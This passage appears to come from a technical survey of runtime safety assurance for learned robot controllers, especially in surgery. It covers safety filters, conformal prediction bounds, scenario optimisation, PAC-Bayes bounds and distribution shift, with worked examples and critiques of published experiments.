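*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies runtime assurance to a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate program with a single rule stops it when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

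This safety system has two proven properties. Whenever the monitoring program records that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. And if the program requests a stop, the component that relays commands to the wheels sends a velocity of zero. In laboratory tests, the robot also stopped every time people moved obstacles into its path.

The written requirement was that the robot stop immediately, but the verification tool couldn't express time limits, so the proof establishes only that the robot eventually stops. At half a metre per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds would use up the entire 5 cm. The second proof also concerns a model of the relay component, written in a verification language, not the Python program that runs on the robot.

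Benjumea and colleagues limit their claim accordingly. Their guarantee covers the monitor's internal decisions, and they say it doesn't account for perception errors, message delays or uncertainty in the motors. The monitor and the navigation software share a computer and a laser scanner, so one fault could disable both. They also point out that stopping isn't always safe, for example if the robot stops near a hazard. (A later section explains why this is a particular problem in surgery.)

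### When the filter has the wrong picture

A faulty state estimate can make a filter actively dangerous. If blood on the lens makes a vessel on the left of the instrument appear to be on the right, the filter will push the instrument left, towards the real vessel, even if the controller commanded it to stay still. No proof about the quadratic program rules this out, because the error is in the vessel position the program is given.

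The F-16's designers faced a similar risk, because a faulty navigation unit could have made the automatic recovery system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They added checks on the supporting systems and blocked the automatic recovery whenever one failed. This works when a conscious pilot is flying. If a learned controller is operating the instrument, blocking the filter leaves nothing to contain the controller, so the robot also needs a way to hand over to the surgeon. A separate sensor for the filter would help, since a shared camera could give the filter and the controller the same wrong data.

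Larger error allowances make such mistakes less likely to cause harm, but they also make the filter more conservative. With the allowances in the first table, the filter stops the instrument from moving closer to the vessel once the measured distance is 3.5 mm, and forces it back if it is already closer. That could prevent a dissection that has to pass 2.5 mm from the vessel. Filters that adjust their allowances as errors change (covered in a later section) can recover some of this space.

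Too many interventions can also lead people to switch the filter off. One pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would be enough. The F-16's designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To find out when pilots would welcome an intervention, the designers had them dive towards the ground and pull up when uncomfortable. They then timed the system to act later than an alert pilot would, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

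*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares how often three filtering methods interfere by examining the set of states in which each leaves the controller alone. A filter can keep every constraint and still be of little use, for example if it holds the tip just outside the no-go zone indefinitely. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by also requiring the system to converge towards its target.

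### Harms that have no boundary on a map

The 2 mm rule suits a filter because the robot can measure and predict its distance from the vessel. Many surgical errors can't be measured so directly. A controller could clip the wrong duct while staying well away from the vessel, and the filter would allow it. For some harms, the team can limit a related quantity that the robot can measure, such as pulling force to reduce the risk of tearing. But the force that tears tissue varies between patients, so a limit low enough for the most fragile tissue may be too low to hold a healthy organ aside.

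*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending safety filters to harms of this kind by using the internal representations of generative AI models in place of geometric coordinates. In its hypothetical example conversation, a filter changes an AI system's advice so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl. The paper presents the approach as a research opportunity, not a working system.

In surgery, a team might train a network on recordings of tissue tearing and use its score as the barrier function b. The filter would also need a model of how each command changes the score, which the team would probably have to learn from data too. A barrier condition based on the score and this model would keep the score above zero if the model were accurate enough. The tissue could still tear if the score reflected the real risk poorly, and the team can only check this by comparing the network's scores with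 what happened to tissue it wasn't trained on.

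## How does conformal prediction turn past errors into bounds?

A safety filter needs limits on sensing and model error, such as the 1 mm and 1 mm/s allowances in the previous section's example. Conformal prediction calculates such limits from recorded errors. It doesn't require equations for the tissue or knowledge of a network's internals, so a team can use it with a model of any size. However, the limits hold with a chosen probability, not in every case.

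### From 99 errors to a bound

Consider a network that estimates the distance from the instrument tip to the vessel in an endoscope image. The team trains it on some recordings and keeps others back as a calibration set, for which it also measures the true distance. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, then takes four steps:

1. Give each of the n calibration cases a score that is higher when the model was more wrong. In this example, the score is the number of millimetres by which the network overestimated the distance.
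2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose α, the acceptable probability that a new score exceeds the bound, and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the bound, C.

The guarantee is P(new score ≤ C) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof extends the first section's ranking argument for 19 runs. Add the new score to the n calibration scores and sort all n + 1. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It is at most C exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k was rounded up, this is at least 1 − α. (Ties can only raise the probability.)

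With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.9 mm, the controller has to keep a measured distance of 2.9 mm to have at least a 95% chance that the true distance is 2 mm or more.

The 95% holds even if the network is inaccurate, but larger errors give a larger C. The calibration cases have to be separate from the training data. A network usually makes smaller errors on images it has trained on, so if those were used for calibration, a new error would tend to rank near the top.

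As with test runs, if the bound is meant for a new patient, all the images from one patient's operation count as a single case. The score for that case could be the largest error in the operation.

Lower failure probabilities require more cases. Lindemann and colleagues show that a finite bound requires n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is 999 cases for α = 0.001. With n = 998, k is 999, but there are only 998 scores. With exactly 999 cases, the bound is the largest error in the set, so a single mislabelled image could determine it.

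### What the 95% refers to

Like the 1-in-20 figure in the first section, the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. For any one set, the coverage (the probability that a new error falls within the bound) may be higher or lower. If the errors are independent and continuously distributed, the coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give less than 95% coverage, and one in 20 gives less than about 91%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

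A team that wants to state its confidence in its own bound can use a higher-ranked error. If it takes the 98th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 95th, it can be 96% confident that the bound's coverage is at least 95%. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler formula for this correction, but it is more cautious and needs more than 600 cases to give a finite bound at 95% confidence.

Neither version gives a guarantee for a particular situation. For example, coverage could be 95% overall but only 50% in the 10% of images where blood covers the vessel.

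The team could calibrate separately on bloody images, which would require at least 19 of them for α = 0.05. It could also divide each error by the error that a second model predicts for that image, so that the bound is wider for bloody images and narrower for clear ones. This usually makes coverage more even across images, but the guarantee is still an average over them. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for every scene.

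### Bounding a whole run

A bound on one error isn't enough for a robot that issues many commands. Suppose a run has 50 steps, and the team wants all 50 errors to stay within their bounds with 95% probability. It can divide the 5% among the steps and calibrate each step's bound at α = 0.001. The probability that any step fails is then at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. This union bound holds even if the errors at different steps are related. However, calibrating at α = 0.001 requires 999 calibration runs, and a ten-minute run at ten commands a second would require 119,999.

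A method that needs fewer runs scores each run by its largest error anywhere along the path. If that error is within the bound, so are all the others in that run. Nineteen runs are then enough for a finite bound at 95%, however long each run lasts.

The disadvantage is that the step with the largest error sets the bound for the whole run. If a model predicts the vessel's position to within 0.2 mm at the first step but only 2 mm at the last, the bound will be about 2 mm at every step. Dividing each step's error by a typical error for that step, estimated from separate data, keeps the early bounds narrow.

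### Verifying a complete task

Conformal prediction can also use scores other than errors, such as the robustness score from signal temporal logic, which the first section introduced. A run's robustness score is positive when the run meets the requirement. Lindemann and colleagues use conformal prediction to verify signal temporal logic requirements.

Suppose the instrument has to get within 1 mm of a target and stay there for two seconds, all within 30 seconds, without ever coming closer than 2 mm to the vessel. Let d(t) be the distance to the vessel and e(t) the distance to the target. The robustness score ρ is

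ρ = min{ min over t of (d(t) − 2), max over t ≤ 28 of [min over s from t to t + 2 of (1 − e(s))] }.

"Always" becomes a minimum over time, "at some point" becomes a maximum over time, and "and" becomes the smaller of the two values it joins. If the tip's closest distance to the vessel was 2.6 mm, and it stayed within 0.7 mm of the target during its best two seconds, the two parts have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and ρ is the smaller score, 0.3.

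The team uses −ρ as the conformal score so that less robust runs score higher. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the lower bound on ρ is the fifth-lowest value. If that value is 0.2, the next run has at least a 95% chance of completing the whole task with 0.2 mm to spare. The team doesn't need a union bound over the parts of the task. If the value is negative, the team hasn't verified the task at 95%, and it can't switch to a percentage that would pass, because the guarantee holds only if α is chosen before seeing the scores.

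A simple count of successes would treat a run with ρ = 0.01 the same as one with ρ = 3. The conformal bound also gives the team a margin for differences between simulation and the real robot. If the real robot's scores can be at most 0.2 lower than the simulated ones, a lower bound of 0.2 in simulation becomes a lower bound of 0 on the robot, which still counts as a success.

The method can also work during a run. A model predicts ρ from the first ten seconds, and the team uses the calibration runs to bound how far such predictions overestimate ρ. If the team declares a run safe only when the prediction exceeds this bound, the probability that a run is declared safe and then fails is at most α.

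### Putting the bound into a controller

The simplest way to use a bound C in control is to subtract it from the tolerance. Lindemann and colleagues simulated a robot that had to pass within 0.6 units of two locations, which it knew only from noisy sensors. They used the larger of the two sensor errors as the score and planned a path within 0.6 − C of the sensor readings. If both errors were at most C, the robot passed within 0.6 units of the true locations.

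When the calibration was repeated 500 times with sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases, the sensor errors stayed within the bound 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the time, respectively, against a target of 95%. The differences are about what chance would produce. The path had no effect on the sensor readings in this example, so planning with C couldn't change the errors that C was meant to bound.

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, put a conformal bound inside a barrier condition, a method they call conformal robustness. They start with a model of the robot's motion learned from data. The score for each calibration run is the largest difference, at any moment, between the true rate at which the state changes and the rate the model predicts. The conformal bound on this score, q, then goes into the filter. For the instrument near the vessel, the condition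 becomes

v − q ≥ −γ(d − 2).

With q = 1 mm/s, this is the same condition as in the previous section, but the 1 mm/s now comes from data instead of an assumption. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the tip keeps its margin for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

Hsu and Tsukamoto tested the method on four simulated systems, using the same kind of bound in Lyapunov conditions when the aim was stability:

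| System | State variables | Duration | Target probability | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2 | 5 s | 90% | 30 |
| Keeping a safe distance from another car | 3 | 5 s | 95% | 30 |
| Steering round an obstacle | 3 | 10 s | 90% | Not stated |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 5 s | 95% | 100 |

The controllers with the conformal bound met their requirements in all four tests, and the same controllers without it had violations. But Hsu and Tsukamoto don't report calibration-set sizes or measured coverage. Even if the 30 starting states in the car-following test were random, 30 runs without a violation would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so they can't confirm the 95% target. The calibration data also had no noise, whereas on a surgical robot the team would have to estimate the true rate of change from imperfect measurements.

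When the barrier function is a neural network, the condition may fail in some states. Hsu and Tsukamoto bound the size of these violations with a second calibration and add the two failure probabilities. If the condition can fall short by 0.5 mm/s and γ is 2 per second, the tip could end up 0.25 mm inside the no-go zone, so the team would have to enlarge the zone by that amount.

There is a more basic problem. Adding q to the controller changes the paths the robot takes, and so possibly the model's errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, show that the guarantee can then fail. (The next section deals with broken exchangeability.)

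### Planning from images with a learned model

Hsu and Tsukamoto's controllers are given the robot's state, but a surgical controller may have only camera images. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a latent world model. An encoder network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and another network predicts how an action will change those numbers. For a rope-handling task, the latent state has 24 numbers, which are 12 features and the latest change in each.

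The method uses conformal prediction in three places. The first use bounds the error of each predicted latent state, and for one of the tasks an additional network adjusts the size of this bound to the situation. The second sets the threshold of a classifier that recognises forbidden states, so that the classifier rarely labels a forbidden state as allowed. The third defines a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states, and the planner must stay within it. The planner then computes a tube around its intended path that should contain the true latent states, and keeps the whole tube out of the forbidden region.

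They tested the planner in simulation, with 35 combinations of start and goal for each task:

| Task | Transitions used to set the error bound | α | Safe runs with error bound | Safe runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a two-joint arm out of a range of angles | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Move a rope over an obstacle | 40,000 | 0.4 | 100% | 69–78% |
| Keep a gripper holding a cube below 9 cm | 49,400 | 0.1 | 94% | 25–31% |

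The error bound clearly helped with the rope and the cube, but these figures measure how often the runs were safe, not how often the prediction errors stayed within the bound. Zero failures in 35 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to 8.2%, and the two failures with the cube are consistent with a rate of up to about 17%.

The formal guarantee is also narrower than readers may infer from the table. Nath and colleagues use a union bound over the steps of a single plan, which has at most ten steps, or half a second for the cube. If each plan may fail with probability 0.1, a union bound over ten consecutive plans puts the probability of any failure at no more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only whether the latent states stay in the tube, so a team would have to add the classifier's own error rate.

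The number of transitions overstates the amount of independent evidence, because many come from the same recorded runs. The main text also describes the calibration transitions as held out, but the appendix says they came from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the models trained on those transitions, the measured errors would be too small. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but they used a version of the planner without the safety bounds.

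### Learning an unsafe region from human flags

Nath and colleagues could label forbidden states with a rule, such as a height above 9 cm, but nobody has such a rule for tissue that is about to tear. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) mentions surgery on deformable tissue as a case where safety is hard to define. In its method, a person watches the controller at work and stops any run that looks unsafe, and the state at that moment becomes a flagged example.

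The score of a new state is its distance from the nearest flagged state. To set the threshold, the method measures the distance from each flagged state to its nearest neighbour among the others. With 25 flagged states and an acceptable miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest of these distances, because ⌈(25 + 1) × (1 − 0.2)⌉ = 21. The robot raises a warning whenever its score is at or below the threshold. On average over possible sets of flagged states, at least 80% of future unsafe runs will trigger a warning.

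This is a form of full conformal prediction, which uses the same data to build the score and to calibrate it. It normally requires a separate calculation for every possible new case, but Feldman and colleagues prove that a single threshold is enough here. In 1,000 repetitions with 30 artificial unsafe points and a coverage target of 90%, average coverage fell between the theoretical limits of 90% and 96.5%.

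They also tested the warnings on a simulated quadcopter whose controller didn't know where the obstacles were. The quadcopter crashed in 52% of the demonstrations, so the method guaranteed that at most 0.52 × 20%, or about 10%, of runs would become unsafe without a warning. It had no collisions in 50 further runs with the warning system. In a separate experiment with 30 real flights, they used a learned unsafe region to make an existing controller safer.

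In surgery, a surgeon could flag recordings in which the tissue looked overstretched. A miss rate of 1% would require at least 99 flagged runs, and a controller that fails in 1% of its runs would need about 9,900 runs to produce them. The guarantee also counts a warning that arrives at the very moment the surgeon would have stopped the run. To leave time to react, the surgeon has to flag the state some seconds before the harm. Nor does the guarantee limit false alarms, although Feldman and colleagues reduced these by also measuring the distance to states from safe runs. (A later section covers alarms and handover.)

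### Scenario optimisation and PAC-Bayes bounds

As with test records, using the calibration set to pick the best of several controllers would make the bound unreliable. Two other methods let a team use the same data to choose a design and bound its failure rate.

Scenario optimisation suits designs with a few adjustable numbers, such as a filter's gain and the width of its margin. The team draws N scenarios at random, each with its own vessel motion and sensor noise, and chooses the best settings that satisfy the requirement in all of them. If the problem is convex (roughly, any blend of two acceptable settings is also acceptable), the probability that the chosen design fails in more than a fraction ε of new scenarios is at most

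Σ (from i = 0 to p − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i),

where p is the number of settings. For a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, one setting requires 59 scenarios, two require 93, five require 181 and ten require 311. With one setting, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the probability of a clean test record.

The team has to know how every candidate setting would perform in every scenario. This is possible in a simulator, but nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient with a different gain. Neural networks also have far too many parameters for this formula, and training them is not a convex problem.

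PAC-Bayes bounds can cover neural networks, but they apply to a probability distribution over controllers. The team chooses one distribution, the prior, before seeing the data and another, the posterior, afterwards. The more the two differ, the weaker the bound. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of that difference. If controllers drawn from the posterior never fail in the n training scenarios, then with confidence 1 − δ their average failure rate on new ones is at most

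1 − exp(−[KL + ln(2√n/δ)]/n).

With 1,000 scenarios and 95% confidence, this bound is 1.7% if KL is 10 but about 63% if KL is 1,000. By comparison, 1,000 failure-free runs of one fixed controller give a bound of 0.3%, but only if the team didn't use those runs in training.

| Method | Main assumptions | What determines the data needed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Exchangeable cases, and a score fixed before calibration | The failure probability α | A new score is within the bound with probability 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets |
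| Scenario optimisation | Independent scenarios and a convex problem | The failure rate, the confidence and the number of settings | With a stated confidence, the chosen design fails in at most a fraction ε of new scenarios |
| PAC-Bayes | Independent scenarios and a prior chosen before seeing the data | The failure rate, the confidence and how far training moved the posterior from the prior | With a stated confidence, a limit on the average failure rate of controllers drawn from the posterior |

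For a large surgical policy, split conformal prediction is usually the most practical of the three, because the team can treat the trained policy as fixed and only needs to observe its runs. Scenario optimisation is more useful for the filter around the policy. If the problem is convex, a team could choose the filter's gain and margin from 93 simulated scenarios, then keep them fixed while collecting calibration runs on the real robot.

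## What happens when the patient or setting differs from the calibration data?

A conformal bound holds for a new operation only if that operation is exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Exchangeability can fail when the surroundings change, for example when the robot moves to a hospital with different patients. It can also fail when the controller changes, for example when a team builds the bound into the controller and the robot then reaches states that the calibration runs never visited.

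### A new hospital

Suppose a team records 100 operations and scores each by the largest error its network makes in estimating the distance to the vessel. In 80 operations with little bleeding, every score is below 1 mm. In the other 20, blood hides the vessel and the scores are 1.1 mm, 1.2 mm and so on up to 3 mm. With α = 0.1, the bound is the 91st smallest score, 2.1 mm.

At a second hospital, 40% of operations involve heavy bleeding, compared with 20% at the first. The bound still covers all the operations with little bleeding but only about 55% of those with heavy bleeding. Coverage therefore falls to about 82%, even though the network performs no worse on either kind of operation.

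### A filter that steers the robot into danger

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues constructed a case in which a conformal bound makes a safe robot unsafe. In surgical terms, let x be the margin in millimetres between the instrument's tip and the no-go zone, and let u be the commanded velocity away from the zone. Their model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong.

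Every calibration run starts with a margin between 0 and 1 mm and uses the command u = −0.3 mm/s. The model predicts that the tip will approach the zone, but it moves away, so every run is safe. For two-second runs and α = 0.1, the bound on the model's error is 1.34 mm/s. The team puts this into a barrier filter with a gain of 0.5 per second, which then requires

u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x.

For any starting margin, the filter commands a speed of at least 0.84 mm/s that is meant to move the tip away from the zone but instead drives it into the zone in under 0.7 seconds. The model's error exceeds the bound in every run, although the bound was supposed to hold in 90% of them. The bound described errors at a single command, and the filter chose commands that no calibration run had used.

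Most teams would notice if their model had the direction backwards. But a less obvious error could cause the same problem if it grows where the filter sends the instrument, such as where tissue starts to stretch.

### Twenty operations, not 10,000 frames

Exchangeability also determines what counts as a case. Suppose a team has 10,000 video frames, 500 from each of 20 operations. Like the 17 tasks on each gallbladder, frames from the same operation aren't independent.

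A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent frames that would estimate the average error about as precisely as the 10,000 frames do. If the correlation between errors in the same operation is ρ, that number is 10,000/(1 + 499ρ), which is 196 if ρ is 0.1 and 40 if ρ is 0.5.

The limit is stricter for rare failures. If the 20 patients and the next one are exchangeable, there is a 1 in 21 chance that the next patient is the hardest of all for the network, and the data place no limit on how large the errors would be in that case. The smallest α the team can claim for a new patient is therefore 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the team treated the frames as independent, it would calculate 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Lowering α to 1% would take 99 patients, and more frames from the same 20 wouldn't lower it at all.

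*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends conformal prediction to grouped data like this. The method assumes that the groups are exchangeable with each other, and that the observations within each group are too. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that this is weaker than assuming all the observations are exchangeable. This assumption may still be too strong for surgical video, because dissection comes before clipping and the frames can't be reordered freely. Scoring each operation by its largest error avoids that problem.

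### Forecasting instruments in pituitary surgery

In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025), Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues describe what they believe is the first use of conformal prediction for surgical guidance. They had 144 videos of pituitary operations, each from a different patient, collected at several centres over ten years. They used 77 to train a network that detects anatomy and instruments, and 57 to train one that forecasts where the instrument will move. Six of the remaining ten patients provided the calibration data, and the other four provided the test data.

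The forecasting network takes 64 frames and predicts the instrument's overall movement during the next eight. Its error averaged 47° in direction and 0.2 in length, relative to image size. The researchers compared split conformal prediction with conformalised quantile regression. In the second method, a network predicts a lower and an upper limit for each scene, and the calibration data are then used to shift both limits. The table gives means and standard deviations for a 70% target over 20 reshuffles of the calibration and test sets.

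| What the interval has to contain | Coverage, split conformal | Width | Coverage, quantile regression | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 69.8 ± 2.3% | 112° | 69.4 ± 2.8% | 104° |
| Length | 67.9 ± 12.9% | 0.31 | 69.2 ± 9.8% | 0.24 |
| Both, no correction | 43.8 ± 9.0% | – | 45.8 ± 6.9% | – |
| Both, each at α = 0.15 | 67.8 ± 6.4% | 212° and 0.50 | 70.0 ± 6.0% | 213° and 0.21 |

If the intervals for direction and length may each miss 30% of the time, a union bound guarantees only 40% coverage for the two together, and the measured coverage without correction was not much higher. Halving the allowed miss rate, α, for each interval restored the joint coverage, but the direction interval then spanned 59% of a full circle. An interval that wide is little help in predicting whether the instrument is about to move towards an artery, and at least one of the two intervals can still miss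 30% of the time.

The split only partly supports a claim about new patients. Sangalli and colleagues correctly kept the test patients out of both training and calibration, but they calibrated on individual video sequences. They argued that these were exchangeable because the network makes each prediction independently. However, independent predictions don't make sequences from the same patient any less similar. With one score per patient, six calibration patients can support an α no lower than 1/7, or about 14%. That would allow a 70% claim, but a 95% claim would need at least 19 patients.

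The average coverage is also weaker evidence than it looks, because randomly reshuffling the same ten patients' data makes the calibration and test sets alike on average. We would therefore expect mean coverage close to the target. The spread is more informative. Sangalli and colleagues attribute the large spread for length to noise in the surgical data, such as surgeons removing instruments from view. They leave violations of exchangeability to future work. Holding back all the patients from one centre would better test a move to a new hospital.

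### Reweighting for a known shift

If a team knows how conditions at the new hospital differ, it can reweight its calibration data in three steps:

1. Give each case a weight equal to its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one.
2. Add up the weights of all the calibration cases and of the new case, whose error is still unknown.
3. Sort the errors and add up the weights from the smallest error upwards, until they reach a share 1 − α of the total. The error at that point is the bound.

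In the two-hospital example, heavy bleeding is twice as common at the new hospital, so the 20 calibration cases with heavy bleeding each get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the other 80 each get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The calibration weights add up to 100, and a new case with heavy bleeding brings the total to 102. The running sum of the weights must reach 90% of this, or 91.8, and it does so at the 16th of the 20 bleeding cases. This raises the bound from 2.1 to 2.6 mm and restores the 90% guarantee.

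Reweighting works only if the mix of cases is all that differs. If the second hospital's endoscope also makes bleeding scenes darker, errors in those scenes may be larger than the calibration data show. Reweighting also can't account for a condition that never occurred in calibration, because there are no cases to give more weight to. Teams usually have to estimate the weights, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that this can reduce coverage.

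### Widening the bound for a limited shift

A team that doesn't know the new conditions may still be able to bound how much they differ from the calibration data. If a new camera can increase any error by at most 0.3 mm, adding 0.3 mm to the bound preserves the guarantee. If instead no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, the team can calibrate at α = 0.02 and still claim 95% coverage. The two hospitals' rates of heavy bleeding differ by 20 percentage points, which is more than the 10 points allowed by α = 0.1, so this second method couldn't give a finite bound there.

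Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the first approach when the controller itself changes. They collect new calibration runs with each version of the controller and use a constant κ, which bounds how much the model's error can grow per unit change in the filter's error allowance.

Suppose the current allowance is 1 mm/s, new runs give an error bound of 1.3 mm/s, and κ is 0.3. Raising the allowance to 1.3 would change the controller again, and the error could grow by a further 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 mm/s. The method therefore looks for an allowance r that also covers the change it causes:

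r = 1.3 + 0.3(r − 1), which gives r = 1.43 mm/s.

This was tested on a simulated robot steering between 17 round obstacles, with a model whose errors were largest near the obstacles. The target was for the bounds to hold in 90% of runs, and each version of the controller had 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. The bounds held in 66.8% of runs with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration each time but no extra margin, and 99.8% with the full method, well above the target. The robot stayed safe in every run with all three methods, so the missed bounds didn't cause collisions here. In a simpler test with a pendulum, a single calibration worked well because the changes to the controller had little effect on the errors.

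The guarantee depends on the allowance κ being large enough. Under the general formula, κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it could become too large to be useful for a long operation. The formula also requires the robot's motion to respond smoothly to small changes, which sudden contact can prevent.

### Adapting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal inference requires no description of the shift. It adjusts the bound as errors occur. At step t, the method calculates a bound from past errors using a working value α_t, then checks whether the next error exceeds it. If it does, err_t is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

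α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which widens the next bound. A success raises α_t by 0.005, so nine successes undo the effect of one miss.

Whatever happens to the data, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT).

If α₁ is 0.1, this is 19/T, which is 19 percentage points after 100 steps and 1 point after 1,900. The guarantee applies to this long-run share, not to any particular step. The first few predictions can all miss, because the method can respond to errors only after they occur.

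Misses can also cluster later in the run, even if the long-run error rate is still 10%. If errors shrink for long enough, α_t can rise as high as 1, where the bound gives no protection. If bleeding then starts, as many as 23 predictions in a row can miss before α_t falls below zero and the bound becomes infinite. At ten predictions a second, an instrument approaching at 1 mm/s would travel 2.3 mm in that time, more than the 2 mm margin.

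*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a related method that raises the bound itself after a miss and lowers it after a success. Its guarantee applies to any W consecutive steps, not only those that begin at the first step. If the size of the adjustments is based on 10% of the largest possible error, the share of misses in any W consecutive steps is at most α + 11/W.

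They tested the method in simulated motorway driving and on a real four-legged robot. When the bound indicated danger, a simple rule switched the simulated car from a fast policy to a safer one. This worked better than training a policy to use the bound as an extra input, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success with the training approach in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*. Their robot reached its goal in 96.93% of simulated runs under familiar conditions, and their method was more robust than earlier ones in three kinds of unfamiliar crowd.

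Both assumptions that Huang, Sharma and colleagues make are harder to meet in surgery. The first is that the robot can soon check whether each prediction was right. A car can measure the distance it predicted a moment earlier, but a surgical robot may never be able to measure the true distance to a vessel under fat. The second is that the robot can make prediction easier by behaving cautiously. A walking robot can slow down to see the ground better, but slowing down doesn't clear blood from a surgical robot's lens.

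### A learned filter that adjusts itself

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the adaptive rule to a safety filter. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, starts with a network that approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi value, which is positive when the robot can still avoid harm. For each command from the task controller, it does the following:

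1. The network predicts the safety value that the command will lead to.
2. The filter subtracts an allowance based on how much the network has overestimated such values so far.
3. If the result is below a set limit, the filter uses a learned backup controller instead.
4. After the next image, the filter calculates the new overestimate and updates α_t and the allowance.

With a limit of 0.1, the filter would accept a predicted value of 0.5 when the allowance is 0.3, but not when recent errors have raised the allowance to 0.45. (This leaves out a small discounting term.)

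The researchers compared it with a filter with no allowance, using two simulated vehicles whose only input was camera images. The first vehicle could only steer, and they varied its speed and steering in ways that training hadn't covered. The second had to avoid fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps per run at which the safety value was below the limit.

| Test | Steps per run | No filter | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter |
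|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, training conditions | About 600 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Steering, varying speed | About 600 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering, varying steering response | About 600 | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Steering, both varying | About 600 | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Fixed and movable obstacles, α = 0.1 | 1,000 | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 |

In the steering tests, α was 0.2, which would let the network's overestimate exceed the allowance in about 120 of 600 steps. The low counts are therefore due more to the network and the backup than to the guarantee. In the obstacle test, the vehicle reached 5.92 goals per run without a filter, but only 1.16 with the fixed filter and 0.80 with the adaptive one.

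The safety values in the table also come from the learned network, not from a count of collisions. The feedback in step 4 compares one of the network's estimates with a later one. The filter can therefore run without knowing the true distance to an obstacle, but it can't detect a danger that the network misses in both estimates. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and don't certify that the backup is safe.

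### Limiting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

A team that wants to improve a controller faces the second kind of failure because its data come from the old controller. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use those data to decide how far the new controller may depart from the old one. Both controllers must choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method caps the probability of each action under the new controller at β times its probability under the old, safe one, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

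Suppose the safe policy takes a wide path around a vessel 90% of the time and a closer, faster path 10% of the time. The new policy takes the wide path 40% of the time and the closer one 60%. Setting β = 2 caps the closer path at 20%, twice its rate under the safe policy. Rescaling so that the two probabilities sum to 100% raises this to a third. If the closer path breaches the margin in 6% of runs and the wide path never does, the risk of a breach is 0.6% under the safe policy, 3.6% under the new one and 2% under the capped one.

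The team doesn't know these risks in advance, so it estimates them by reweighting the safe policy's recorded runs according to how likely the capped policy is to choose the same actions. The method starts with a small cap β and raises it as long as the estimated risk stays at or below α. The estimate includes a pessimistic allowance for the new case, and the final guarantee adds a term for how much β would change if one calibration case were replaced.

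None of the experiments involved controlling a robot. In a test of choosing training examples, one of the three datasets describes the kinematics of a robot arm, but the task was to predict values in a table. There the method kept the rate of constraint violations at the 20% target. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences designed to resemble problems in molecular biology. Without the method, the share of its proposals that violated the constraints rose above 80%. Moderate limits reduced the violations and slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A third test, on medical question answering, used a related method to filter out false claims.

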